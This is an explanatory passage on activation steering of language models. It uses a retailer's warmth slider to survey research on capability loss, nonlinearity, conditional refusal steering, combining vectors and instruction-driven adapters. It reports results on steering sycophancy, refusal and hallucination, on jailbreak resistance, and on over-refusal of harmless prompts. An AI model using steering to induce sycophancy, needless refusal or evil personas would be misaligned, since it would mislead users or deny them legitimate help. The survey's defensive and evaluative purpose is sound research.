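A capability budget limits losses only on the tasks it includes. Raj tested the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on two tasks that had not been used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (another measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 6.6% on average. It rose more at higher relative strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.819.

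The retailer should therefore set its limit on performance loss using the tasks its assistant does, such as calculating refunds and quoting delivery dates correctly. MMLU would be a poor measure of either. Broader test suites can catch losses the retailer hasn't thought to test for.

The behavioural gains did not always carry over to free writing either. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again with the settings from the 3-point budget. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which ones came from a steered model:

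| Behaviour | Steered towards less | Unsteered | Steered towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering increased and decreased sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and the hallucination vector increased hallucination in whichever direction Raj applied it. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, Llama 3.1 failed to finish at least one answer within 4,096 tokens, a fault that a multiple-choice test can't detect. Raj did not check the scores against human judgements, but the results are a good reason to choose the steering strength by testing it on the kind of text the product will write.

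Changing the subject can also weaken the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Where the gain on the original subject was clear, the median case kept a little under half of it. If the retailer tunes warmth on replies about late parcels, it should expect a different amount of warmth in replies about faulty goods.

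### Can one vector mean several things?

Tuning is simpler if a longer vector always produces more of the same behaviour. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two experiments that challenge this assumption. In one, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards a different task, and only that task. One task was to write with negative sentiment. If a warmth slider worked this way, moving it from 25 to 50 could replace the warmth with something unrelated.

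In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task.

The two results contradict two parts of the linear representation hypothesis: that the length of a vector represents the intensity of a concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt concludes that researchers should stop relying on the hypothesis and put their effort into strong evaluations.

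Hewitt trained the vectors to behave strangely, and an activation has thousands of numbers, so training has a lot of room to find unusual directions. A difference in means from ordinary contrast pairs may never behave like this. Hewitt replies to this objection that he sees no reason to call a difference in means more natural, especially since trained vectors often steer better. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it precisely. He also accepts that additive steering works well and that some directions may be linear.

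A good deal of evidence suggests that steering has orderly effects within a limited range of strengths. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that the effect was nearly linear at small strengths. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that three personality traits rose steadily with α, although it excluded every setting that worsened perplexity by more than 50%. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), earlier work found that steering raises a concept's log-probability linearly when the model represents the concept as a direction. In other cases the effects are less clear.

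Hewitt's experiments prove that a vector's meaning can change with its strength, but they don't establish how often this happens with ordinary vectors. Evidence from traits such as personality suggests that it is uncommon at moderate strengths. Both findings can hold if linearity is a local approximation that works for some vectors over some range of strengths. The retailer can use that approximation within the range it has tested, but good results at strengths of 1 and 2 are weak evidence of how the vector will behave at 4. If the retailer trains the vector by gradient descent at a single strength, it should test more strengths, because that training doesn't control the vector's effect at the others.

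*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a geometric reason why the claim about adding vectors is weaker, even without Hewitt's result. Three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in a two-dimensional space, so moving along one must shift at least one other. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but it may have to represent even more concepts.

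### Building a slider for users

The retailer might want to let its staff or customers set the warmth. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built a control like this for preferences such as budget or luxury. They first ran five models at strengths from −30 to 30 on 30 real requests, such as for travel plans and gift ideas. Each model had its own range in which the text stayed readable, and within it the preference changed almost linearly with strength. They then gave users a slider from −100 to 100 that covered only the usable range of Gemma 2 9B.

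Fourteen people tried four versions: the slider, prompting alone, and two that set the strength for them. The slider's position correlated with the preference expressed in the answers at 0.54. The correlation between the answers and the preferences people had stated beforehand was 0.46 with the slider and 0.11 with prompting alone. The slider's correlations are moderate, the study was very small, and people were not significantly more satisfied with the slider than with prompting.

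One of the automatic versions had users choose between pairs of answers generated at different steering strengths, and moved the strength towards their choices over two or three rounds. For one participant it settled on −75, strongly towards budget options, and the participant then had to keep asking for designer gifts. A system that estimates the strength should therefore show the estimate and let the user correct it.

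A slider also needs a scale that means something to the user. The retailer could have a language model grade warmth from 0 to 100 at several strengths and then work backwards from the results. Suppose the average scores are as follows:

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth score | 40 | 46 | 62 | 74 | 77 |

For a warmth of 68, halfway between 62 and 74, the slider should set α to about 1.25. The first half-step in strength adds 6 points and the second adds 16, so a slider tied directly to α would seem to respond slowly at first and then abruptly. The slider shouldn't offer a warmth of 90, because steering can't reach it.

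Even a calibrated control will be approximate. *Persona Dosing* reports average errors of 4.7 to 6.2 points for requested trait scores, with a trained controller rather than a fixed vector. Depending on the model, only 14 to 22 of the 28 requested scores were achievable. A few labelled positions, such as "neutral", "friendly" and "very warm", would imply less precision than a 100-point scale, and the retailer could test every one of them. Another option is to train a steering adapter on several strength levels.

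Hewitt's first experiment is a reason to test positions between the ends of the slider as well as the ends. His second matters if the retailer adds another slider, say for brevity. The retailer should then test the combinations it lets people choose, as well as each slider with the other at zero.

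## Steering only some requests, and several behaviours at once

The retailer now has a warmth vector with a tested strength, but the basic method adds it to every token of every reply. That includes replies to customers who ask for an order number or how to split a refund between two cards. Neither reply needed to change, and steering may make the second less accurate. The problem is worse with refusal, because a model that declines every request is useless. Much of the work on selective steering therefore began with refusal.

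### Testing the request before steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in their case for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one. The model gets the behaviour vector only if the activations for the prompt pass a test:

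h′ = h + f(s)αv

Here s measures how closely the activation h lines up with c, and f(s) is 1 if s is on the correct side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

To build c, Lee and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in each example prompt, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component. For harmful requests, they used 4,050 machine-written prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and an equal number of ordinary instructions.

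To calculate s, they project h onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c, and take the cosine similarity between h and this projection. That simplifies to

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

If the activation has length 50 and the part along c has length 10, s is 0.2. In practice, the researchers also squash the numbers in the projection to between −1 and 1, which they say makes the test more predictable. The formula ignores sign, so an activation that points directly away from c scores as high as one that points towards it. This may partly explain why the requests to steer score above the threshold at some layers and below it at others. A search over the training prompts finds the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separate the requests to steer from the rest. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected scores below 0.048 at layer 7 as the condition for steering.

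The test runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt passes, v goes in at every step of the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: vector always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: vector always on | Harmless: CAST |
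|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |

The condition removed nearly all of the unwanted refusals. In six of the seven models, it also let through 7 to 16 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the always-on vector did, mostly because the test missed some of them. A developer can move the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake, but this increases the other.

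### Rules for a deployment

A developer can combine several of these tests, each with its own layer and threshold. An "or" rule applies the refusal vector if the prompt passes any of the tests, as in "if the request is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". An "and" rule applies it only if the prompt passes all of them. Combining tests can also compound their errors. If five tests each fire wrongly on 2% of ordinary requests, an "or" rule could fire wrongly on as many as 10%. If two tests each catch 85% of the requests that should be refused, an "and" rule could catch as few as 70%.

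Reversing the comparison gives a "not" rule, which is probably the most useful kind for a company. The retailer could build a condition vector from questions about its products and add the refusal vector whenever a question doesn't match, so that the model declines questions about anything else. It wouldn't have to list the other subjects customers might ask about. Lee and colleagues restricted models to single subjects in this way, using 700 example prompts for each subject. The models also refused kinds of request that weren't in the training examples, such as gambling and financial advice. For most subjects, the rule worked better than a prompt with the same restriction.

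It worked best when the permitted subject was very different from the others. The rule may therefore confuse questions about a competitor's coats with questions about the retailer's own, since the two are close in meaning. It should have less trouble with a request for a poem. Greetings and complaints aren't about products either, so the retailer should include them among the permitted examples.

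*Steering to Say No* takes this further with image-and-text models. A deployer's policy may forbid questions the model was never trained to refuse. Telling such a model to refuse often has no effect, so comparing its activations with and without the instruction gives a weak vector. The method instead appends a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to each forbidden question and compares the activations with those for the question alone.

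The method then trains a small network to change the activations. The network learns to reproduce the shift towards refusal for forbidden questions and to leave the activations unchanged for permitted ones. A penalty also keeps its average changes for the two groups perpendicular. Training used 200 questions of each kind, with school and university subjects standing in for policies.

Across four models and six subjects, the steered models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of forbidden questions and at most 10.5% of permitted ones, according to human raters. Without the perpendicularity penalty, the one model tested refused at least 80% of permitted questions in every subject. Fine-tuning on the same small dataset usually produced fewer of the required refusals, and prompting produced very few. But these were older models that rarely obeyed an instruction to refuse, so prompting would probably work better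 on current models. Subjects such as biology are also easier to tell apart than the cases a real policy has to distinguish.

### When the action is a tone instead of a refusal

Lee and colleagues suggest that condition vectors could control most kinds of steering, but they tested only refusal. A rule such as "if the customer is complaining, sound more apologetic" has the same form as a rule for when to refuse. Mistakes would usually do less harm, since an unnecessary apology is better than an unnecessary refusal. But CAST decides only once, at the start, whether to steer, which is too crude for tone.

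One answer is to set the strength again at each token. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep each steering vector fixed and train a gate that calculates its strength from the current activation:

α = w·h + b

Each layer has its own list of numbers w and single number b, which are trained to make example answers with the target behaviour more likely. If the reply is already formal, for example, the gate can add little or nothing. The tests covered nine languages and 14 behavioural targets, including formal and informal style and funny and serious tone. On average, the gates beat a constant strength on all nine models, by 1.3 to 21.9 points out of 100, and beat prompting on seven.

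*GAPS* (2026) describes a finer version that also selects which numbers in the activation to change. It changes a number only when its current value fits the examples of unwanted behaviour better than those of wanted behaviour.

Tone also raises the question of which vector to use. An apology suits a late parcel and enthusiasm suits a birthday present, although both count as warmth. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, treat whether to steer and which vector to use as separate problems:

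h′ = h + λ g(h_q) v(h_q)

Here h_q summarises the activations for the request, g sets how much to steer, v supplies the vector, and λ is the overall strength.

For g, they find the few directions along which the requests that need steering vary most. They then measure how much of a new request's activation lies within those directions:

s = ‖part of (h_q − μ) within the directions‖² / ‖h_q − μ‖²

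where μ is the average activation for the requests that need steering. If h_q − μ has length 10 and the part within the directions has length 8, s is 0.64. The basic version sets the threshold near the bottom of the scores for known examples, so nearly all of them pass, and it needs no examples of ordinary requests.

To compute v, they take the difference between a preferred and an unwanted answer to each training request, then cluster these differences. The average of each cluster is a candidate vector. A small trained network mixes the candidates according to the request and adds a correction.

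Weng and colleagues tested how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and how truthfully they answer. The figures are percentages for Llama models with 8 billion parameters and for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Jailbreaks resisted, Llama 3.1 | Jailbreaks resisted, Qwen | Truthful answers, Llama 3 | Truthful answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.4 | 20.6 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
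| CAST | 83.1 | 67.3 | 50.3 | 48.2 |
| FineSteer | 98.1 | 99.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 |

They then removed each part in turn on Qwen. Without the gate, mathematics accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97% to 34%, compared with 95% when the gate was used. With the gate but only one fixed vector, mathematics accuracy was 94%, but truthful answers fell from 54.3% to 50.9%. The gate therefore protects ordinary tasks, while the choice of vector makes the steering more effective.

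Weng and colleagues argue that one direction is enough to make a model refuse a request, but that untruthful answers have many causes and need different corrections. Warmth is arguably more like truthfulness than refusal, so choosing among several vectors may help the retailer too. FleetPilot already does something similar with vectors from a user's own history. But FineSteer's published tests don't cover tones, personas or models above 9 billion parameters.

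### Why vectors interfere

The retailer also wants short replies, so it might add a brevity vector to the warmth vector. If the two vectors are not perpendicular, adding either one also moves the activation along the other.

Let w and b be the directions for warmth and brevity, both scaled to length 1, with cosine similarity ρ. The retailer adds pw + qb. In the linear picture, the amount of a behaviour depends on how far the activation lies along its direction, so the shifts are

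warmth: p + qρ
brevity: q + pρ

Suppose the angle between the warmth and brevity vectors is 117°, so their cosine similarity ρ is about −0.45. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured this angle between a concise and an expert tone in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding 4 units of warmth alone shifts brevity by 4 × −0.45 = −1.8 units, so the replies get longer. Adding 4 units of both warmth and brevity shifts each by only 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 units.

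The retailer could raise both strengths to make up the difference, and the table shows how much they would have to rise. Its last row uses the similarity of 0.46 that Ghasemi and colleagues found between casual and empathetic tones.

| Angle | ρ | Shift in each behaviour from 4 units of each vector | Units of each vector needed to shift both by 4 | Length of the combined vector at that strength |
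|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117° | −0.45 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 90° | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 63° | 0.46 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

If the two vectors partly oppose each other, the retailer needs a combined push about a third longer than with perpendicular vectors to get the same result, and longer pushes damage the text more. If the vectors overlap, the retailer gets more of both behaviours than it wants unless it lowers both strengths.

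Unequal vector lengths make this worse. In one set of personality traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If the warmth vector is 2.8 times as long as the brevity vector and the retailer uses the same α for both, it might add 11.2 units of warmth and 4 of brevity. With an angle of 117° between the vectors, brevity then shifts by 4 − 5.0 = −1.0, so the replies come out longer than they would without steering.

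Results for tones show that steering helps less as more tones are requested at once. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding vectors raised the average score for the requested tones by 1.95 points out of 10 for one tone, 0.66 for two and 0.27 for three. Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, raised it by 2.31, 0.88 and 0.57. At each token, ORBIT checks which of the tones the activation points away from, then rotates the relevant part of the activation towards a mixture of those tones without changing its length. It needs no training beyond the contrast pairs.

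Steering two behaviours at once can work poorly even when their vectors are nearly perpendicular. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards both a chosen output language and conciseness, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. The vectors were close to perpendicular, with a slight overlap at later layers, but the combination generally did worse than a prompt asking for both. One answer that they present as a success is in ungrammatical German and leaves out herd immunity, which the question asked about.

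Removing the overlap between two vectors may not stop them interfering either. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports an experiment that subtracted from one behaviour's vector its component along another's. The corrected vector still produced the second behaviour in up to 80% of cases. Later layers process the activation nonlinearly, so the calculation above covers only the interference that can be measured from the angle between the vectors. In an extreme case, the sum of Hewitt's two trained vectors steered the model to a third task.

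### Training vectors to work together

Another approach is to train the vectors jointly. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do this with a method called MAT-Steer. Their example is the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model steered only to be helpful may accept the premise, while one steered only to avoid bias may decline to answer. MAT-Steer gives each behaviour t its own vector θ_t and its own gate G_t, which produces a number between 0 and 1 for every token:

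h′ = h + Σ G_t(h) θ_t

The bias gate can then open at "harmed" and stay almost closed at "the". After the addition, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

Training makes the steered activations from bad answers resemble the activations from good ones. It doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question, because it compares the two groups as a whole. Three penalties limit interference:

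- A penalty on opening the gates for good answers, which need no correction.
- A sparsity penalty on the gates for bad answers, so that only a few vectors act on each token.
- An orthogonality penalty, the sum of the squared cosine similarities between vectors, which pushes them towards right angles.

For the concise and expert tones above, the squared similarity is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, and perpendicular vectors would bring it to zero.

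Nguyen and colleagues trained a single intervention on Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Best fine-tuning method on average | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Best earlier steering method on average | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

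In a separate test, GPT-4 scored written answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-Steer's answers had a higher average score than answers from prompts with examples in 67.6% of comparisons, and a higher average score than answers from the best earlier steering method in 55.8%.

The sparsity penalty improved truthfulness scores more than the orthogonality penalty did. Training without any of the penalties reached 53.8% on the truthfulness test. Adding only the orthogonality penalty raised this to 54.4%, and adding only the sparsity penalty raised it to 56.7%. Steering too many tokens may therefore be a bigger problem than the angle between the vectors. But the test scores only one behaviour, so it could easily miss a conflict with the others.

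Gurgurov and colleagues give the clearest evidence that joint training helps with style. They combined each of nine languages with each of 14 behavioural targets and averaged the scores over nine models. Adding constant vectors together scored 49.6 out of 100, and a prompt asking for both scored 72.4. Separately trained gates scored 64.8, and jointly trained gates scored 82.5. A separately trained gate is trained only on activations without the other vector, so the strengths it sets are wrong when both vectors are active. ORBIT scored 48.2, slightly below plain addition, so its advantage on English tones did not carry over.

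Joint training requires a separate training run for each new combination of behaviours, with example answers that show all of them at once. It also lowers the model's scores on knowledge and reasoning. The average for two Llama models across four tests fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with two jointly trained behaviours and 61.2% with three, though two constant vectors lowered it much further, to 41.6%. If the retailer wants only warmth and brevity, it should first try steering for warmth and asking for short replies in the prompt.

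## Steering from a written instruction with one trained adapter

The retailer's warmth vector took about 150 contrast pairs, several checks, and a search over layers and strengths. If staff now ask for playful replies, or for replies that always mention the returns policy, the retailer has to repeat most of that work. Joint training adds another run for every combination of behaviours. The retailer could manage this for three or four behaviours, but not for a product that lets each customer type in what they want.

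Sparse autoencoders supply thousands of directions, but none is guaranteed to produce the behaviour a developer needs, as Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperSteer*. They and others have instead trained a single network that reads an instruction, such as "sound warm and relaxed", and computes the change to the activations. Such a steering adapter can handle instructions that were not in its training data. But a developer could also put the same instruction in the prompt, so the adapter is useful only if it offers something that prompting doesn't.

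### HyperSteer: from text to a vector

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network's computation. Sun and colleagues built it from a copy of the model being steered, with some of the later layers removed. The copy takes the instruction as input and attends to the original model's activations for the user's request. It then computes one vector, which the original model adds to its residual stream at every token.

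Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on example answers from AxBench covering about 16,000 concepts. On 500 concepts left out of training, HyperSteer scored 0.934 out of 2 with Gemma 2 9B, while prompting scored 1.091. Among the AxBench vectors trained for one concept each, the best scored 0.630, even though they were tested on the concepts they were trained on.

A version of the hypernetwork that read only the instruction, without the request, scored much lower, at 0.633. Each doubling of the number of training concepts raised the score by roughly the same amount. The hypernetwork's main drawback is its size. For Gemma 2 9B, it has about 9.2 billion parameters, as many as the model it steers.

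### FLAS: several small steps

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single vector with a series of small moves. Their method, FLAS, trains a network v that takes the current activation, the instruction c and the time t, and computes which way and how fast to move. Starting from the original activation h₀, FLAS takes N steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

The flow time T sets the steering strength. With T = 2 and three steps, each step moves the activation by two thirds of v. If v were always the same vector, the total move would be Tv, which is the basic steering formula with α = T. FLAS instead recomputes v after each step and separately for each token.

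On Gemma 2 2B, three steps scored 1.015 on unseen concepts, compared with 0.837 for a single step. The early steps go in much the same direction for every concept, and the later ones turn towards the particular concept. The direction of the total move also varies between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

FLAS is much smaller than HyperSteer, with 255 million trained parameters for Gemma 2 9B. Jin and colleagues reported that it scored 1.113 on unseen concepts, compared with 1.091 for prompting, which would make it the first trained steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. But its lead on this model did not hold when *DIAL* tested the released version with shorter answers and a different set of requests. In that test, FLAS scored 0.987 and prompting scored 1.060.

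AxBench scores don't measure accuracy. In one of Jin and colleagues' own examples, the concept was numerical references and the question was why city dwellers can't see the stars. The steered answer cited 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in damage. These figures look invented, but the answer outscored a prompted one that explained light pollution without such numbers. A retailer that quotes refunds and delivery dates would have to check their accuracy separately.

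### UniSteer: part of the way back to noise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, adapted a technique from image generation. They mix a real activation a with random noise a₀ in varying proportions:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta

A network takes the mixture and a description of the text that produced a, and learns to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the real activation. This teaches it what activations typically look like for text that fits a description such as "be concise".

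UniSteer moves the current activation partway back towards noise, using a description of the existing text. It then moves the activation forward again, using a description of the text the user wants. Going further back allows a larger change. A single description can contain several requirements, so there are no separate vectors to interfere with one another.

The gains on prompts with several requirements were small. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on prompts with up to five or up to ten requirements and measured the share of answers that met every requirement a program could check. UniSteer raised that share from 10.4% to 13.1% on prompts with up to ten requirements, but it stayed at 21.5% on those with up to five. For persona traits on the same model, UniSteer averaged 81.8 out of 100, barely above the 80.7 for an ordinary difference-in-means vector.

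UniSteer also needs 10 to 50 steps for each edit, and Shi and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model and benchmark. They tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and did not test long answers, conversations or complex reasoning.

### DIAL: learning the levels in between

Like ordinary steering vectors, HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer are built from texts that either show a behaviour or don't, so their training includes no examples of intermediate strengths, such as half as much warmth. To address this, *Persona Dosing* trains FLAS further on personas, then measures how strongly each trait comes through at different flow times. In a test of three traits on a Qwen model, the resulting scale could be used to reach 11 of 12 requested levels with coherent text, compared with 8 of 12 for calibrated difference-in-means vectors. But the developer has to repeat the measurements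 for each new persona.

DIAL, which appeared in October 2026, gets its intermediate levels from the model itself. The teacher for its adapter is classifier-free guidance, which mixes the model's predictions without the instruction (p_base) and with it (p_prompted) at a chosen level α:

p_α ∝ p_base^(1−α) × p_prompted^α

A level of 1 is ordinary prompting, and higher levels exaggerate the instruction.

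Suppose the retailer's model is about to start a reply about a late parcel, and the only candidates for the first word are "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Without an instruction to be warm, "Sorry" has a probability of 20%. With the instruction, it has 60%. The teacher's probabilities are then:

| α | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |

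DIAL pays for guidance's second run of the model during training, so that the adapter can later approximate these probabilities in a single run. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a request and an instruction, and draw a level between 0.5 and 2 at random.
2. Have the steered model write an answer. The model sees only the request, while the adapter receives the instruction and the level.
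3. Run the unsteered model over that answer with and without the instruction, and compute the teacher's probabilities at every token.
4. Adjust the adapter to bring the steered model's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The adapter trains on the steered model's own answers because the model has to continue from its own text when in use. Training only on polished examples would not prepare it to continue from an awkward sentence it had written. The method also needs no example answers and no second model to write or grade answers, so a developer can extend the training to a new kind of instruction by writing more instructions.

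### The change to the activation

The adapter works at a single layer, usually about halfway through the model. At each token, it uses attention to combine the current activation h with the activations for the instruction and for the 16 most recent tokens. From these it computes a direction u of length 1, a threshold τ and a norm weight λ between 0 and 1. Both τ and λ depend on the level α. The edit then has two parts:

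h_P = h + max(0, τ − u·h) u

h′ = [λ + (1 − λ)‖h‖/‖h_P‖] h_P

The first formula measures how far the activation lies along u. If this is below the threshold, the formula adds just enough of u to reach it. If it is already past the threshold, neither formula changes the activation. Stolfo and colleagues' formatting method also raised the activation to a target, but it used the same direction and target at every token.

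The second formula adjusts the length (norm) of the result. With λ = 1, the activation keeps the extra length it has gained. With λ = 0, it returns to its original length, so the edit changes only its direction. Values in between give intermediate lengths. The adapter sets λ at each token.

Suppose h = (0, 3), u = (1, 0), τ = 4 and λ = 0.5. The activation's position along u is 0, so the first formula adds 4 units and gives h_P = (4, 3), which increases the length from 3 to 5. The second formula multiplies h_P by 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.8, so h′ = (3.2, 2.4), which has length 4. This also reduces the position along u from 4 to 3.2, below the threshold. If the next activation is (5, 1) and u and τ are the same, the adapter doesn't change it, because its position along u is already above the threshold.

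For Gemma 2 9B, the adapter has 20.6 million trained parameters, about a twelfth as many as FLAS. Training took about 4 hours on one H200 graphics processor, compared with 19 hours for FLAS and 102 for HyperSteer. Each adapter works with only one model, so the retailer would have to train another if it changed models.

### Results on concepts

The DIAL team trained one adapter on 14,880 concept descriptions and tested it on 100 others with Gemma 2 9B:

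| Method | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.060 |
| Guidance, α = 2 | 1.115 |
| FLAS, T = 2 | 0.987 |
| DIAL, α = 1 | 0.765 |
| DIAL, α = 2 | 1.036 |
| Prompt and DIAL, α = 0.5 | 1.111 |
| Prompt and DIAL, α = 1 | 1.218 |

DIAL alone roughly matched the prompt, and the two together clearly beat either one. Raising the level α from 0.5 to 2 steadily increased the score for expressing the concept from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. FLAS scores ranged only from 0.60 to 1.26. Writing the desired level into the prompt changed the score by at most 0.21, even with wording that ranged from "very slightly" to "extremely".

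At a level of 1, DIAL steers more weakly than the ordinary prompt it is meant to match. Its concept score was 0.93, compared with 1.13 for the teacher, and it needed a level of about 1.25 to match the teacher's score. A likely reason is that a written instruction influences every layer, while the adapter edits only one.

The teacher also limits what the adapter can learn. On Gemma 2 2B, which follows prompts less well, DIAL scored 0.718 on unseen concepts, while FLAS, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, scored 0.830. Combining DIAL with the prompt still gave the best result, 0.942.

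### Results on personas

For personas and exact requirements, the team trained new adapters for six models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters, using SteerIF, a collection of 98,625 instructions without answers. The test personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, apathetic, humorous, impolite and optimistic, and none of them appeared in training. The table shows average trait scores out of 100, where each answer's score is the median from three language model judges.

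| Model | No instruction | DIAL, α = 0.5 | DIAL, α = 1 | DIAL, α = 2 | Prompt | Prompt and DIAL, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.1 | 30.6 | 75.8 | 90.9 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2 | 25.7 | 64.4 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 53.6 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.4 | 15.3 | 46.5 | 80.8 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 21.5 | 38.7 | 65.3 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
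| Ministral 8B | 20.2 | 22.8 | 48.3 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 90.8 |

The average scores rise with the level on every model, though Llama never gets close to its prompted score through steering alone. Scores also differ widely between traits. On Gemma, humour scored 78.3 at α = 0.5 and 95.8 at α = 1, while apathy scored 3.1 and 24.9. The same α therefore produces different amounts of different traits, so the retailer would still have to calibrate its warmth slider.

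High steering strengths made the answers less coherent. With DIAL alone at α = 2, coherence was between 10 and 34 points lower than with a prompt. On Gemma it was 73.9 instead of 84.2, and on Ministral 44.7 instead of 78.2. On Gemma, the prompt also produced slightly more of the trait, so prompting is the better choice for a persona at full strength. DIAL is more useful for intermediate strengths, which a prompt doesn't reliably reach.

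Adding DIAL to the prompt isn't always worthwhile either. At α = 1, it raised Phi-4's trait score by 13 points but lowered its coherence by about 11. Llama's coherence fell by about as much, while its trait score rose by only half a point.

More seriously, 42% of Llama's steered answers at α = 1 degenerated into near-nonsense when tokens were sampled from the full vocabulary, compared with 5% of its prompted answers. Restricting sampling to the 64 most likely tokens solved the problem, and the Llama scores in the table use that restriction. The training compares only the most likely tokens, so the adapter's effect on unlikely ones may be poorly controlled. On the other five models, at most 0.1% of answers degenerated.

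### Results on exact requirements

IFEval checks answers with a program, and a prompt passes only if the answer meets all of its requirements. In the tests of DIAL alone, the instruction was given to the adapter and left out of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of the 541 prompts that passed.

| Model | No instruction | DIAL, α = 2 | Prompt | Prompt and DIAL, α = 1 | Prompt and DIAL, α = 2 |
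|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 | 53.8 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 49.9 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 47.5 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.0 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.8 | 57.1 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.5 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 66.4 |

Steering alone did worse than the prompt alone on all six models. Adding DIAL to the prompt at α = 1 improved results on five of them by 2 to 12 percentage points and made almost no difference on Qwen. At α = 2, the combination did worse than the prompt alone on Qwen, Llama and LFM2.5, so increasing the steering strength is not a safe way to enforce a rule.

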